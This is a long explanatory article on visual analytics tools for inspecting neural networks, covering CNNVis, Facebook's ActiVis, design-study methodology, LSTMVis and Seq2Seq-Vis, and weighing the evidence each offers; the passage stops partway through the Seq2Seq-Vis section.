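# Visual Analytics Systems for Deep Learning: How They Were Designed and Who Used Them

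## What visual analytics is and what it set out to show in neural networks

Visual analytics is a research field that combines automated data analysis with interactive graphics, so that people can reason about data too large to read through. In about 2016, its researchers began building interactive systems for looking inside neural networks, the models behind most of modern artificial intelligence. They built them mainly for the people who design and train networks, who can measure how well a network performs but often cannot tell why from the millions of numbers it contains.

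### The field and its venues

Keim, Kohlhammer and colleagues (2010), in *Mastering the Information Age*, trace visual analytics back to the statistician John Tukey, whose 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis* urged analysts to explore data interactively instead of using charts only to present finished results. The term "visual analytics" came later. In 2004, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a centre for visual analytics under the leadership of the US Department of Homeland Security (Wong, Rose and colleagues, *Walking the Path*). A year later, a panel led by the centre published a research agenda defining the field as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces".

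Keim and colleagues prefer a definition in which the computer does more of the work. In their account, an algorithm first computes a model or summary of the data and a graphic displays it. The analyst notices something, changes a parameter or selects part of the data, and the algorithm runs again. Their early example is a 1990s chip-design system in which an experienced designer watched a numerical optimiser and redirected it when it went wrong. They also amend Ben Shneiderman's well-known 1996 rule of interface design, "Overview first, zoom/filter, details on demand". They argue that with very large data, an overview of everything hides the interesting patterns and the user has no idea where to zoom, so their version begins "Analyse first, show the important".

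The main venue for visual analytics is IEEE VIS, a yearly conference that began in 1990. The field had its own track there, VAST, which joined as a symposium in 2006 and became a full conference in 2010 (Isenberg, Heimerl and colleagues, 2017, *vispubdata.org*). From 2011 some VAST papers appeared in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* (TVCG). In 2021 the IEEE VIS organisers merged VAST with its two sister conferences, on information visualization and scientific visualization. The European counterpart, EuroVis, also began in 1990 and publishes its papers in *Computer Graphics Forum*. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly elsewhere, at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, so a system for inspecting networks could be published at VIS without many of the people who build networks hearing of it.

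### What there is to see inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. *Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) describes a small one that sorts email into spam and not spam. It is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An email enters as 82 numbers, one per term. These feed 100 intermediate units, which feed the output. An output near one extreme means spam and near the other means ordinary mail, while a value in the middle means that the network cannot separate the two. The inputs, the intermediate units and the output each form a layer, and the middle one is called a hidden layer. Researchers use "unit", "node" and "neuron" almost interchangeably.

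An activation is the number that a unit produces for a particular input. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2 for the word "free" and −3 for the word "meeting". An email containing only "free" gives a sum of 2, and one containing both words gives −1. A common choice of function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activations are 2 and 0. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are mostly right.

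Convolutional networks, which are used for images, apply the same small window of weights at every position and compute a weighted sum at each one. The sums form a map, and a window together with its map is called a channel. A channel whose weights respond to vertical stripes gives high values along a picket fence and near-zero values over the sky above it.

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time. At each step it computes a vector, called the hidden state, from the current word and the previous hidden state. One entry of the vector might rise when the text opens a parenthesis, stay high through the words inside, and drop when the parenthesis closes. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that displays such changes, and also uses "hidden state" for a single entry of the vector. Transformers, the design behind current language models, don't carry a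 hidden state from word to word. Instead, they compute for each word how much to draw on the other words available.

Two graphical devices recur in nearly all the systems. The first is the projection. A layer of 100 units turns every input into a list of 100 numbers, which is a point in a 100-dimensional space that nobody can picture. A projection method such as t-SNE or UMAP draws those points on a flat map, keeping similar lists close together as far as possible. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues applied this to standard sets of test images in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. Each image becomes a dot, and images that the network represents similarly form clumps. They mapped the neurons in the same way. No flat map can preserve all the distances, so a clump is worth investigating but doesn't prove that a group exists.

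Coordinated views are linked graphics in which a selection in one changes what the others show. Tzeng and Ma used an early version with their second network, which classified the points of a brain scan. When the user clicked on a point in the scan, the drawing of the network beside it changed to show how the network had processed that point.

### From Tzeng and Ma to CNNVis

That link between data and network was the main idea of Tzeng and Ma's system. Earlier tools had drawn only the weights, which Tzeng and Ma said give "no direct clues" as to how a network does its task. A large weight into a hidden unit may have little effect if the next weight along the path is tiny. When the user selects a single data point, their system therefore multiplies the two weights on each path and draws the connection as thick as the product. For a whole set of data, they adapted an older score by G. David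 Garson, which divides each of these products by the total for its hidden unit and then adds up the shares for each input. In the formula as they print it, the second weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the score depends only on the first layer and doesn't correct for a tiny second weight.

The pictures were still informative. In the spam network, the inputs for "free" and "need" appeared large. The input for "http" appeared smaller because the term, though present in almost all the spam, is also common in ordinary mail. In a network that found tissue boundaries in a head scan, Tzeng and Ma removed the four hidden units that looked least important, which reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by about 0.5%. From another view, which showed the points the brain classifier was unsure about, they could see that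 the training examples had all come from the lower part of the scan. But Tzeng and Ma report no users other than themselves, and they concede that the drawing becomes cluttered as a network grows. Their spam classifier was already hard to read with fewer than 200 units.

Over the next decade networks grew far beyond that size. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, credit Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus with making visualization popular among machine-learning and computer-vision researchers, through a method that projects what a layer has learned back into pixels. Such methods typically produce a grid of small pictures, one per unit. Liu, Shi and colleagues designed CNNVis, a system from Tsinghua University, partly in response to these grids. In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016; published in TVCG in 2017), they objected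 that a grid does not show what a neuron contributes to recognising different classes of image, or how neurons work together.

CNNVis draws the network as a diagram running from input to output, as Tzeng and Ma had done, but before drawing it merges neighbouring layers and then groups similar neurons. A neuron here is what the previous paragraphs called a channel. The test network sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as airplane and truck, and had 50,000 training images. For a layer of 256 neurons, that makes 12.8 million activations, even at one number per neuron and image. CNNVis averages each neuron's activations over all the images of a class, which leaves ten numbers per neuron and 2,560 for the layer. A standard clustering algorithm then groups neurons whose ten numbers are alike, on the assumption that similar activations mean similar roles. Each cluster appears on screen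 as a rectangle filled with image patches that strongly activate neurons in the cluster. The user can drag a misplaced neuron to another cluster.

To show the connections between clusters, Liu and colleagues first bundled lines that ran close together on the screen. The experts they consulted found this tidier but useless, because it mixed strong connections with weak ones. The final version computes two strengths between any two clusters, the average of the positive weights and the average of the negative ones, because positive and negative weights would cancel in a single average. It then looks for sets of clusters in one layer that all connect to the same clusters in the next with similarly strong weights, draws each set's connections as one bundle, and hides the remaining weak connections.

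Six deep-learning researchers, three of them co-authors of the paper, advised on the design of CNNVis over twelve months and supplied the test cases. In the most telling case, an expert had changed the formula that measures the network's errors, and training had stalled. CNNVis showed him that the weights were hardly changing outside the top two layers and that almost all of them were negative. Each layer receives only zeros and positive numbers, so negative weights produce negative sums. ReLU turns these sums into zeros, and the training method doesn't change the weights of a unit whose output is zero. The expert inserted batch normalization, which rescales the sums before ReLU is applied. Training then worked, and the error rate was 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the original network.

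He had earlier spent a long time printing out intermediate values to track down the same fault and had given up, which is decent evidence that the picture helped him find the cause. The error rate is weaker evidence, because batch normalization was already a published technique and often improves accuracy even when nothing is wrong. He also came from the group that had shaped the tool. Even in that group, people needed an hour or two to learn the display, and two of the experts at first thought a rectangle represented a single neuron rather than a whole cluster.

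### The common problem and the people who had it

CNNVis handled its ten classes well, but Liu and colleagues expected trouble above about a hundred, and the standard ImageNet collection has more than a thousand. Its diagram also did not suit recurrent networks, which loop back on themselves. Every later system faced some form of the same difficulty, because a network has too many units to draw and people feed it too many examples to inspect. Studying a few numbers doesn't help either, since no one can interpret an activation of 0.7 without knowing which inputs raise it, which lower it, and what the next layer does with it. The survey *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017) divides the early attempts into point-based ones, like the maps of Rauber and colleagues, and network-based ones, like CNNVis. Point-based maps show which inputs or neurons resemble each other, but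 not how the neurons are connected. Network diagrams show the connections, but are legible only if an algorithm removes most of them.

The details a designer can leave out depend on who will use the tool. After meeting with a language-processing group and a computational-biology group, Strobelt and colleagues distinguished three roles. Architects develop new kinds of network or adapt existing ones. They train many variants, know the internals well and want to compare what the variants have learned. Trainers apply a known design to their own field, as a bioinformatician might with protein sequences. They understand the main ideas of training but care chiefly about the application. End users, by far the largest group, run a finished network on new data and, when a result looks wrong, want to know what happened. The examples Strobelt and colleagues give are data scientists and product engineers,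 so even the end users are technical people. They designed LSTMVis for architects, added trainers after feedback on a first prototype, and left end users to future work.

Architects and trainers are both model builders, a term that covers anyone who designs, trains or debugs a model. Visualization researchers broadly agreed that model builders needed help but disagreed about where to start. Facebook started with its own engineers and designed ActiVis together with them. LSTMVis and its successor Seq2Seq-Vis were built to let users form a hypothesis about a model and test it on the screen. Summit extends the approach of CNNVis, in which the computer first summarises the network and people then explore the summary. Google built the Language Interpretability Tool because it preferred one general tool to a new system for every type of model. Researchers in machine-learning interpretability work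 on methods for explaining what a trained model computes, and publish mostly at machine-learning venues or through AI laboratories. Many of them would start, before any tool exists, with a claim about the model precise enough for an experiment to refute.

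## The case for designing a tool with its users: ActiVis at Facebook

ActiVis came out of a design study. *Design Study Methodology* (Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner, 2012) defines this as a project in which visualization researchers analyse a real problem faced by experts in another field, build a system that helps to solve it, test the design and draw lessons for later designers. The project must involve real users and real data, but a well-justified combination of existing kinds of graphic is enough.

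### Why begin with the users' problem

The main argument for this order of work is that early mistakes ruin the later work that depends on them. *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) divides design into four levels. Designers first find out what the users do and what data they have, then restate the problem in general terms, choose graphics and interactions to suit it, and finally write the algorithms. Each level takes its input from the one above, so a fast program that draws a clear picture is useless if nobody had the problem it addresses. Munzner describes the four possible failures, with "they" for the users and "you" for the designer: "they don't do that", "you're showing them the wrong thing", "the way you show it doesn't work" and "your code is too slow".

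Restating the problem, which Munzner calls abstraction, is often the hardest part. The designer has to translate a question in the users' vocabulary into generic operations, such as sorting, comparing or finding anomalies, on a generic type of data, such as a table or a network. The question has to be fairly narrow, such as how genes interact in a particular set of measurements, because a goal like "cure disease" is too broad to translate. Designers can also mistake the data type. A family tree, for example, isn't a tree in the mathematical sense, because every child joins two branches.

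Munzner's example of a wrong abstraction comes from the early web. People got lost while browsing, so designers drew them maps of the links between pages. But nobody needs a mental picture of the whole network to find a page, and even well-drawn maps only gave users more to think about. The paper she cites for this mistake is one of her own, from 1995.

The levels also determine what counts as evidence. Timing the code doesn't show whether a picture is readable, and a laboratory test doesn't show whether anyone does the researchers' chosen tasks in real life. To learn whether an abstraction is right, researchers have to watch the intended users do their own work with the tool, preferably over a long period after its release. Munzner found such field studies "far too rare". She treats adoption as a weaker signal because good tools often fail to spread and some bad ones succeed, but it does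 show what people choose to do. The visualization field took the argument seriously, and *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* won a ten-year Test of Time award at the information visualization conference in 2019.

### Nine stages and what they guard against

Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner turned this reasoning into a procedure with nine stages: learn, winnow, cast, discover, design, implement, deploy, reflect and write. They drew on 21 of their own design studies, at least three of which they consider failures, and listed 32 pitfalls across these stages.

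The first three stages come before the project itself. Researchers start by learning the visualization literature, so that they don't choose a poor design simply because they don't know a better one. Next comes winnowing, in which they talk to many possible collaborators and keep few, rejecting projects where there is no real data, the users have no time or no new tool is needed. In the casting stage, they establish who will use the tool and who has the power to stop the project. A common error here is to mistake a fellow tool builder, who may never have spoken to the users, for a user.

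Two of the failures show what can happen when researchers skip these checks. Four researchers spent two years on PowerSetViewer. While waiting for real data, they built an elegant algorithm and tested it on synthetic data. When the real data arrived, they found that they had designed the algorithm for the wrong abstraction. In the WikeVis project, a fellow tool builder promised to introduce the researchers to the analysts quickly, but the person in charge then refused any meetings until there was a tool to try. The researchers built a prototype from a vague description and invented data, and gave up after months of work.

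In the discover stage, researchers study the users' work. Most people describe their own analysis inaccurately, so Sedlmair and colleagues recommend watching them work and interrupting with questions, as well as interviewing them. The design stage is meant to keep researchers from settling on their first idea. For the implement stage, Sedlmair and colleagues advise paper sketches and quick prototypes, because code that took a lot of effort to write is hard to throw away. Deployment shows whether the tool helps with real work, and they consider several weeks a bare minimum for this stage. In the reflect stage, researchers test existing design guidelines against their experience, which makes the project research rather than only engineering. Sedlmair and colleagues recommend allowing a few months for the writing, and they warn against telling the story in chronological order, explaining too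 much of the users' field and publishing too soon.

They also offer a way to decide whether to use a graphic at all. If users can state a task precisely and all the necessary information is already in the computer, a program may be able to do it without anyone looking at a graphic. Finding out why a network misreads certain sentences is a vaguer task, and some of the knowledge it requires, such as which sentences any decent model should get right, is in the engineers' heads.

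Designing a tool with its users is slow. A typical design study takes months or even years, according to *A Design Study Process Model for Medical Visualization* (2025), and other researchers have proposed a "Lite" version. Meyer and Dykes (2019), in *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study*, accept the design study as a standard method but find that the resulting papers concentrate on working software that experts like, rather than on what the researchers learned along the way.

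### What Facebook's staff needed

Work on ActiVis began in April 2016. In *ActiVis*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) call their method participatory design and cite neither the nested model nor the nine stages, but their project followed much the same course. Two of the four authors, Pierre Andrews and Aditya Kalro, worked at Facebook and had co-written a paper on its machine-learning platform, so they were fellow tool builders of the kind described in the warning above. The team also held design sessions with more than 15 of the intended users, who were engineers, researchers and data scientists from several Facebook teams.

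The platform, FBLearner Flow, let employees train a model without writing code. They picked a ready-made workflow, filled in a few settings and got back measures such as accuracy and precision. For decision trees, an older and simpler kind of model, they could also inspect the model's inner workings in an interactive graphic. ActiVis was meant to provide something similar for neural networks.

In the sessions, the team learned that people already checked models in two ways. Some followed individual instances, often from a private collection of examples whose correct labels they knew. This works well for a short text, which anyone can read, but badly for an instance made up of thousands of numbers. Others preferred to check subsets, such as all articles on one topic or from one period.

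Kahng and colleagues identified six design challenges from the sessions. Facebook's models took in text, images and numerical features, sometimes all for a single post, and the training data often ran to billions of rows. The networks had complicated architectures, while many existing tools assumed that layers ran in a single sequence from input to output. Engineers also built so many different models that a tool needing special code for each would have been impractical. Users defined subsets of the data in many different ways, and they needed to examine instances and subsets together. These last two challenges came directly from how users worked and shaped the display most, while the first four mainly concerned Facebook's data and models. Kahng and colleagues don't report how many people raised each challenge.

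The team derived three goals from this list. ActiVis should show instances and subsets in one view so that users could compare them. It should connect an overview of the whole model with close inspection of one part. It should also be flexible enough to work at Facebook's scale with the data types and classification models that FBLearner already handled.

### Two rejected versions

The first version of ActiVis showed the activations of every layer side by side. Each dot stood for a neuron's average activation over a subset of instances, and a single instance appeared as a background colour behind the dots. Since there was only one background, users could not compare two instances.

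The second version gave each instance its own row of dots, like each subset. This solved the comparison problem, but the screen still showed a block of dots for every operator (a step in the model's calculation), and a complex model could have close to a hundred operators. Users found this overwhelming, and some engineers doubted that it would work for other models. Users were also often interested in only a few parts of a network. The team therefore moved the model's structure into a separate panel and displayed activations only for the part the user selected.

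A smaller revision followed the same pattern. One researcher wanted more than the average for each neuron, so the team tried adding the variance and distribution. Other researchers warned that these could mislead, because statistics for single neurons may miss patterns across many neurons. The team added a t-SNE map of the instances instead.

Parsons and Shukla (2025), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, studied 11 expert designers through design exercises, diaries and interviews, and found that they kept redefining the problem as they tried out solutions. They criticise the nested model and the nine stages for treating the problem as largely settled before design begins. This is slightly unfair to Sedlmair and colleagues, who say designers usually return to earlier stages. But the ActiVis team did learn part of the problem from its failed solutions. It gave instances and subsets the same treatment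 only after building a display that couldn't compare instances. Design sessions at the start would not have been enough if the engineers hadn't stayed to criticise the prototypes.

### How the final version works

The top of the screen shows the computation graph, a diagram of the model's calculation that runs from left to right. It contains operators, such as convolution or matrix multiplication, and variables, the arrays of numbers that pass between them. TensorFlow, Google's software for building networks, saves space by drawing operators as nodes and variables as lines between them. ActiVis draws both as nodes, with dark rectangles for operators and circles for variables. Variables contain the activations that users want to see, and a circle is easier to find than a line. The graph often has more than 100 nodes, so users can zoom and pan.

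Clicking a circle opens the neuron activation matrix for that variable. Each row is an instance or a subset, each column is a neuron, and a darker dot means a stronger activation. The demonstration model sorts 5,500 questions into six classes, such as questions about a location or a number. Sorting the columns by their activations for the location class puts the neurons that respond most to location questions at one end, which makes it easy to spot other rows with a similar pattern.

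The t-SNE map next to the matrix shows each instance as a dot, coloured by its true class. Pointing at a subset's row in the matrix highlights its members on the map, and clicking a dot adds that instance to the matrix as a new row. This link matters because people easily read too much into such maps. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that people use projections both to explore data and to confirm ideas, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. In ActiVis, a user who notices a clump can add several of its members to the matrix and check whether their activations are alike.

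A third panel shows instances as small squares grouped by true class, with the misclassified ones in a separate column. The fill colour shows the true class, and the border colour shows the predicted class.

By default, ActiVis creates one subset for each class. Users can use almost any property of the data or the results to define others, such as questions that contain "Where", people over 20, or everything the model gave a particular label. For images, a developer can create a subset of pictures with dogs by using the output of another program that recognises objects.

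The rows for subsets contain averages, which an invented example makes easier to follow. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, that there are four instances, and that the user has defined one subset of instances 1 and 2 and another of instances 2, 3 and 4. The matrix would then hold these numbers, drawn as lighter and darker dots:

| Row | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
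| Instance 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Instance 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Instance 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Subset of 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Subset of 2, 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0 |

ActiVis computes all the averages in a single matrix multiplication. The activations form a matrix A, with a row for each instance and a column for each neuron. A second matrix, S, records who belongs where. It has a row for each instance and a column for each subset, with a 1 if the instance is in the subset and a 0 if it isn't. Swapping the rows and columns of S gives its transpose, Sᵀ. For subset j and neuron k, the product of Sᵀ and A is

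(SᵀA)ⱼₖ = S₁ⱼA₁ₖ + S₂ⱼA₂ₖ + … + SₙⱼAₙₖ

where n is the number of instances. Every instance outside the subset contributes zero, so the sum is the neuron's total activation over the members. In the example the totals are (1.6, 0.4, 0) for the first subset and (0.9, 1.7, 0) for the second. The last step is normalisation, which here means dividing each total by the size of its subset. Dividing by 2 and by 3 gives the averages in the table. Instance 2 counts towards both, since subsets may overlap.

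A user would see at once that the first subset mainly excites neuron 1 and the second mainly neuron 2. The third neuron never fires, which could mean that the layer has more neurons than it needs, or that none of these four instances contains what the neuron responds to. Most of neuron 1's average of 0.3 in the second subset comes from instance 2, and instance 4 contributes nothing. A user who sees only the average would miss this, so it helps to show the instances in the same matrix.

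### Fitting it into Facebook's platform

A developer makes a model work with ActiVis by adding three function calls to its code, *preprocess*, *process* and *postprocess*, which save the necessary data during training. When training ends, FBLearner shows a link that opens ActiVis in the browser. Anyone who trains the model from then on can use ActiVis without writing code.

A large model may have hundreds of variables, and storing all their activations would take a lot of time and space. The team learned in the design sessions that people usually care about only a few, such as the last hidden layer. ActiVis therefore computes activations in advance only for variables that the developer lists in the *preprocess* call, and users can request others through FBLearner. Similarly, the instance panel shows a sample of about 1,000 instances, to which users can add their own test cases, because the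 staff had said they were mainly interested in a small number of representative examples. These two shortcuts are the project's best evidence for talking to users first, because a team designing from the data alone would have had to guess how people worked.

ActiVis still has to compute the subset averages over the full data. For a fixed number of subsets and neurons, the multiplication time grows in proportion to the number of instances, and in practice it is about as long as the time needed to test the model. Kahng and colleagues tried ActiVis on a dataset with 5 million training instances, the largest test they give a figure for, and say it can handle the billions that FBLearner supports.

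ActiVis worked only for classification, and it could not yet handle a layer whose number of neurons changes with the input, for example with the number of words in a document. Adding a subset required loading the dataset into memory to check which instances belonged to it, so users couldn't define subsets in real time. The team gave this last limit low priority because people often knew beforehand which subsets they wanted.

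### Three employees, an hour each

Kahng and colleagues evaluated ActiVis with three employees who worked with text, whom they called Bob, Dave and Carol. In each 60-minute session, the researchers spent the first 20 minutes asking about the participant's usual work, then introduced ActiVis. The participants then explored their own models and data while thinking aloud.

Bob, a software engineer with expertise in language processing, was building models that detect what a person intends, such as recognizing that someone who writes "I need a ride" is looking for transport. He started from the computation graph, looked around the convolutions, and discovered how and where his model used padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. He then opened the convolution's output and saw that some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced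 little activation. Dave, a newer engineer, mostly prepared training data for the same kind of task. Both he and Bob valued being able to enter their own test cases. Carol, a data scientist with a doctorate in language processing, found that some texts with very different content had unexpectedly similar activations and that some neurons never fired. She suspected that different training settings would improve the model and decided to change them.

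These very short studies qualify as case studies by the standard of Sedlmair and colleagues, who reserve the term for real users with real problems and real data. Bob's discovery about padding is limited but convincing evidence, because he learned something specific about a model he already worked with. Carol's session ended with a plan, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the new settings helped. The participants' appreciation is weaker evidence, because people who work closely with researchers tend to be kind about their tools, and Sedlmair and colleagues regard liking a tool as necessary but far from sufficient. Three people are also too few to show how often a tool would help.

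Two other users in the paper, Susan and Alice, are imaginary. Susan trains the question classifier and sees that it often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of the misclassified questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", so she makes a subset of all questions that begin that way. The model's activations for this subset show no clear pattern. She concludes that the model may not have learned to distinguish the different uses of "What is", and trains new models that consider longer runs of words. The dataset is public and the screens come from a working model, but the developers of ActiVis made the discovery themselves. *Designing a Visual Analytics System for Industry-Scale Deep Neural Network Models* (2017), the team's two-page summary of the project, mentions the case studies but describes only Susan's story in detail.

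Alice is a fictional user whom Kahng and colleagues invented after talking to several teams about how they might adopt ActiVis. She works on ranking models, which choose content to recommend. She has billions of data points and no favourite examples yet, so she works only with subsets of the data. She sees that many neurons are hardly active and trains models with fewer of them, some of which perform better. This invented scenario is the paper's only example of a model improving after someone has used ActiVis.

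Kahng and colleagues label both stories as scenarios, as Sedlmair and colleagues recommend. ActiVis was already running on Facebook's platform, though Kahng and colleagues give no figures for its use. They say they had not yet studied its effect on how Facebook's staff trained their models, and they planned a longer study of its effect on everyday work there. Munzner considered field studies of this kind the main test of an abstraction.

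## The case for letting users test their own hypotheses: LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

While the ActiVis team built its display around the habits of Facebook's engineers, Hendrik Strobelt, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hanspeter Pfister, Alexander Rush and their colleagues built LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis around the hypotheses that experts usually have about what a model has learned or why it made a mistake. Strobelt and colleagues wanted LSTMVis users to state a hypothesis about what the hidden states of a recurrent network capture, refine or reject it based on the evidence, and compare the findings across models and datasets.

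LSTMVis is named after long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose update rule helps it retain information over many words. Three of the four models in the published examples are language models, which use the hidden state after each word to compute a probability for every possible next word. An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state, which Strobelt and colleagues found easier to work with. The "hidden states" in their examples can come from either vector. LSTMVis reads these vectors from a file saved after training, so it works with almost any recurrent network but can't change anything inside one.

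### Selecting a phrase and finding its matches

Most earlier visualisations of hidden states were heatmaps, with a column for each word, a row for each state and a colour for each value. Strobelt and colleagues built a heatmap prototype but dropped it. Heatmaps become hard to read as the number of states grows, and values are harder to judge from colour than from position. The rows also suggest that neighbouring states are related, although the model doesn't use their order.

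The team switched to a parallel coordinates plot. Each word has a vertical axis, and each state is a line that crosses the axes at the height of its value. If a state responds to an opening bracket, its line jumps at the bracket. In an early version, users selected lines by marking an interval on every axis, which was tedious for long phrases and took their attention away from the text. In the final version, they drag across the words and set a single threshold, ℓ, for the whole phrase.

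If a user selects "a little prince" with a threshold of 0.3, LSTMVis collects every state that is "on" throughout the phrase, meaning its value is at least 0.3 at all three words. These states form the set S₁. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves fewer states. The user can also require the states to be off at the word before the phrase, the word after it, or both, which removes states that were on for a longer stretch. Extra tracks under the text can show grammatical labels or the model's most likely next words. The team added these tracks because users of the first online version asked for them.

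The next step is to find other passages that switch on the same states. For a candidate passage from word a to word b, LSTMVis computes

S₂ = { c : hₜ,c ≥ ℓ for every t from a to b }

where hₜ,c is the value of state c at word t. It ranks the candidates by how many states S₂ shares with S₁. If there is a tie, the candidate with fewer extra states ranks higher, and the length of the passage settles any tie that remains. For S₁ = {3, 7, 9}, three candidates would rank as follows:

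| Rank | States on throughout the candidate | Shared with S₁ | Extra states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7, 9, 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 7, 9, 12, 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 7 | 2 | 0 |

The last candidate has no extra states but is missing state 9, and candidates are ranked by overlap first. A passage with states 3, 7 and 9 on, plus forty others, would therefore still rank above it, even though most of its active states have nothing to do with the selection.

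The datasets typically contain more than a million words, so LSTMVis first discards passages in which too few of the S₁ states are on. It then lists the 50 best matches, one per row, and can colour the words by their grammatical labels. If the user guessed that the selected states track noun phrases, a list full of noun phrases supports the guess and a mixed list counts against it.

### Four tests, from parentheses to chords

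Strobelt and colleagues first tested their method on an artificial language whose structure they knew. It consists of parentheses, nested up to four deep, and digits that give the current depth, as in "0(1(22)1)0". They trained an LSTM on this language, with two layers of 300 states, and selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4. Several states were active at that point, and the matches were, as expected, other passages at depth four, of varying lengths.

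The LSTMVis test on real language used a two-layer model with 650 hidden states, trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Selecting "a very marked improvement" and requiring the states to switch off at the last word brought up only noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. The model was trained only to predict the next word, without labels for noun phrases.

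Strobelt and colleagues write that LSTMVis "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis" and can only offer clues. So they worked outside the tool, computing S₁ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a set that linguists had labelled. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. Noun phrases and verb phrases separated on the resulting map. This is much better evidence than the match lists because it covers a whole labelled collection, not just the 50 passages most similar to one selection. But the team published only the map, with no number for how well the groups separate. The map also doesn't show that the model uses these states when it predicts a word.

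Answering that question requires changing the states. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this with another two-layer LSTM, with 650 units per layer. They set one unit at a time to zero and tested whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Switching off one unit reduced accuracy on this kind of sentence from 92% to 48%. Another unit had a similar effect when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural.

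LSTMVis's matching rule would also fail to detect when the unit for singular subjects is storing one. The unit stores a singular subject as a strongly negative value, but LSTMVis counts a state as on only when its value is at or above the threshold. A user might still notice the line dropping in the plot.

The third test involved an outside user, a genomics researcher who contacted the team after LSTMVis appeared online. His network, part recurrent and part convolutional, predicted where proteins bind to DNA and was trained on a sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs. At his suggestion, or after conversations with him, the team added zooming, automatic scaling and support for any number of annotation tracks. With LSTMVis he noticed that one layer used very few of its states and that another showed artefacts from a poorly aligned convolutional layer. He used both observations in his later experiments,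 although Strobelt and colleagues don't report whether the model improved. This is the best evidence of usefulness among the four tests, because he was working on his own problem. It is weaker evidence for hypothesis testing, since he seems to have found both faults by exploring.

The last model was trained on 219,000 chords to predict the next chord in rock and pop songs. Some of its states were meaningful on their own, switching on at the start of a standard progression and staying on until it resolved, even when the number of chords varied. In text and DNA, the team rarely found single states that made sense, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. This supports the decision to let users select sets of states.

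### What LSTMVis left out

Strobelt and colleagues report that a model with more than 500 hidden states is hard to analyse as a whole, and their own newspaper model had more than that. They tried reducing the number of states automatically but found the results harder to interpret, because users lost the connection to the data. They also tried starting from an overview, with summary statistics or projections of all the hidden states. On large datasets these revealed few interpretable patterns, so LSTMVis starts from a phrase the user chooses.

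A later paper, *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, makes the opposite choice and opens its system with a t-SNE map of all the hidden states, where each dot's colour shows what the model would predict if the text ended at that word. The paper criticises LSTMVis for showing patterns in the states but not how they relate to predictions or how much each word matters. The two results are compatible because one of the later system's main examples sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so a single colour scale covers every possible output. A language model chooses among thousands of words, so its map can't be coloured as simply.

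Matches from a single collection of text can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, a widely used transformer model, that seemed to respond to song titles because the sentences that activated it most contained them. In a different dataset of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. LSTMVis matches on sets of states, which may be more reliable than single neurons, but the noun-phrase example still comes from one newspaper. A careful user would repeat the search on other texts, as the goal of comparing datasets already implies.

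### The five stages of a translation

The group's next system dealt with models that turn one sequence into another, mainly for translation. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Seq2Seq-Vis* that engineers lost a way to investigate mistakes when neural networks replaced hand-written rules. In a rule-based system, an engineer could find the rule that caused a mistake, look up the examples that had motivated it, and try an alternative. Seq2Seq-Vis is meant to make the same three steps possible for a neural network. The user examines each stage of the calculation, connects it to training examples, and tests what would have happened if one stage had produced something else.

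The encoder first turns each word of the source sentence into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. The decoder produces similar vectors for the translation, but only from the words generated so far.

The attention stage connects the two languages by comparing the current decoder vector with every encoder vector. Each comparison is a dot product (multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results), which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For a source sentence of three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies the encoder vectors by their weights and adds them together to form the context vector, which in this example consists mostly of information about the first word. In the prediction stage, the model combines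 the context vector with the decoder vector and computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary.

The final stage is a search, because the most likely next word doesn't always lead to the most likely sentence. Suppose that after "it gets" the model gives "to" a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38. If the most likely ending has a probability of 0.2 after "to" and 0.5 after "dark", the totals are 0.08 and 0.19, so "dark" is the better choice. A program that always takes the most likely next word would choose "to". Beam search instead extends K partial translations at each step and keeps the K most likely results. A good word can still be dropped, because it is ranked against the continuations of all the other partial translations.

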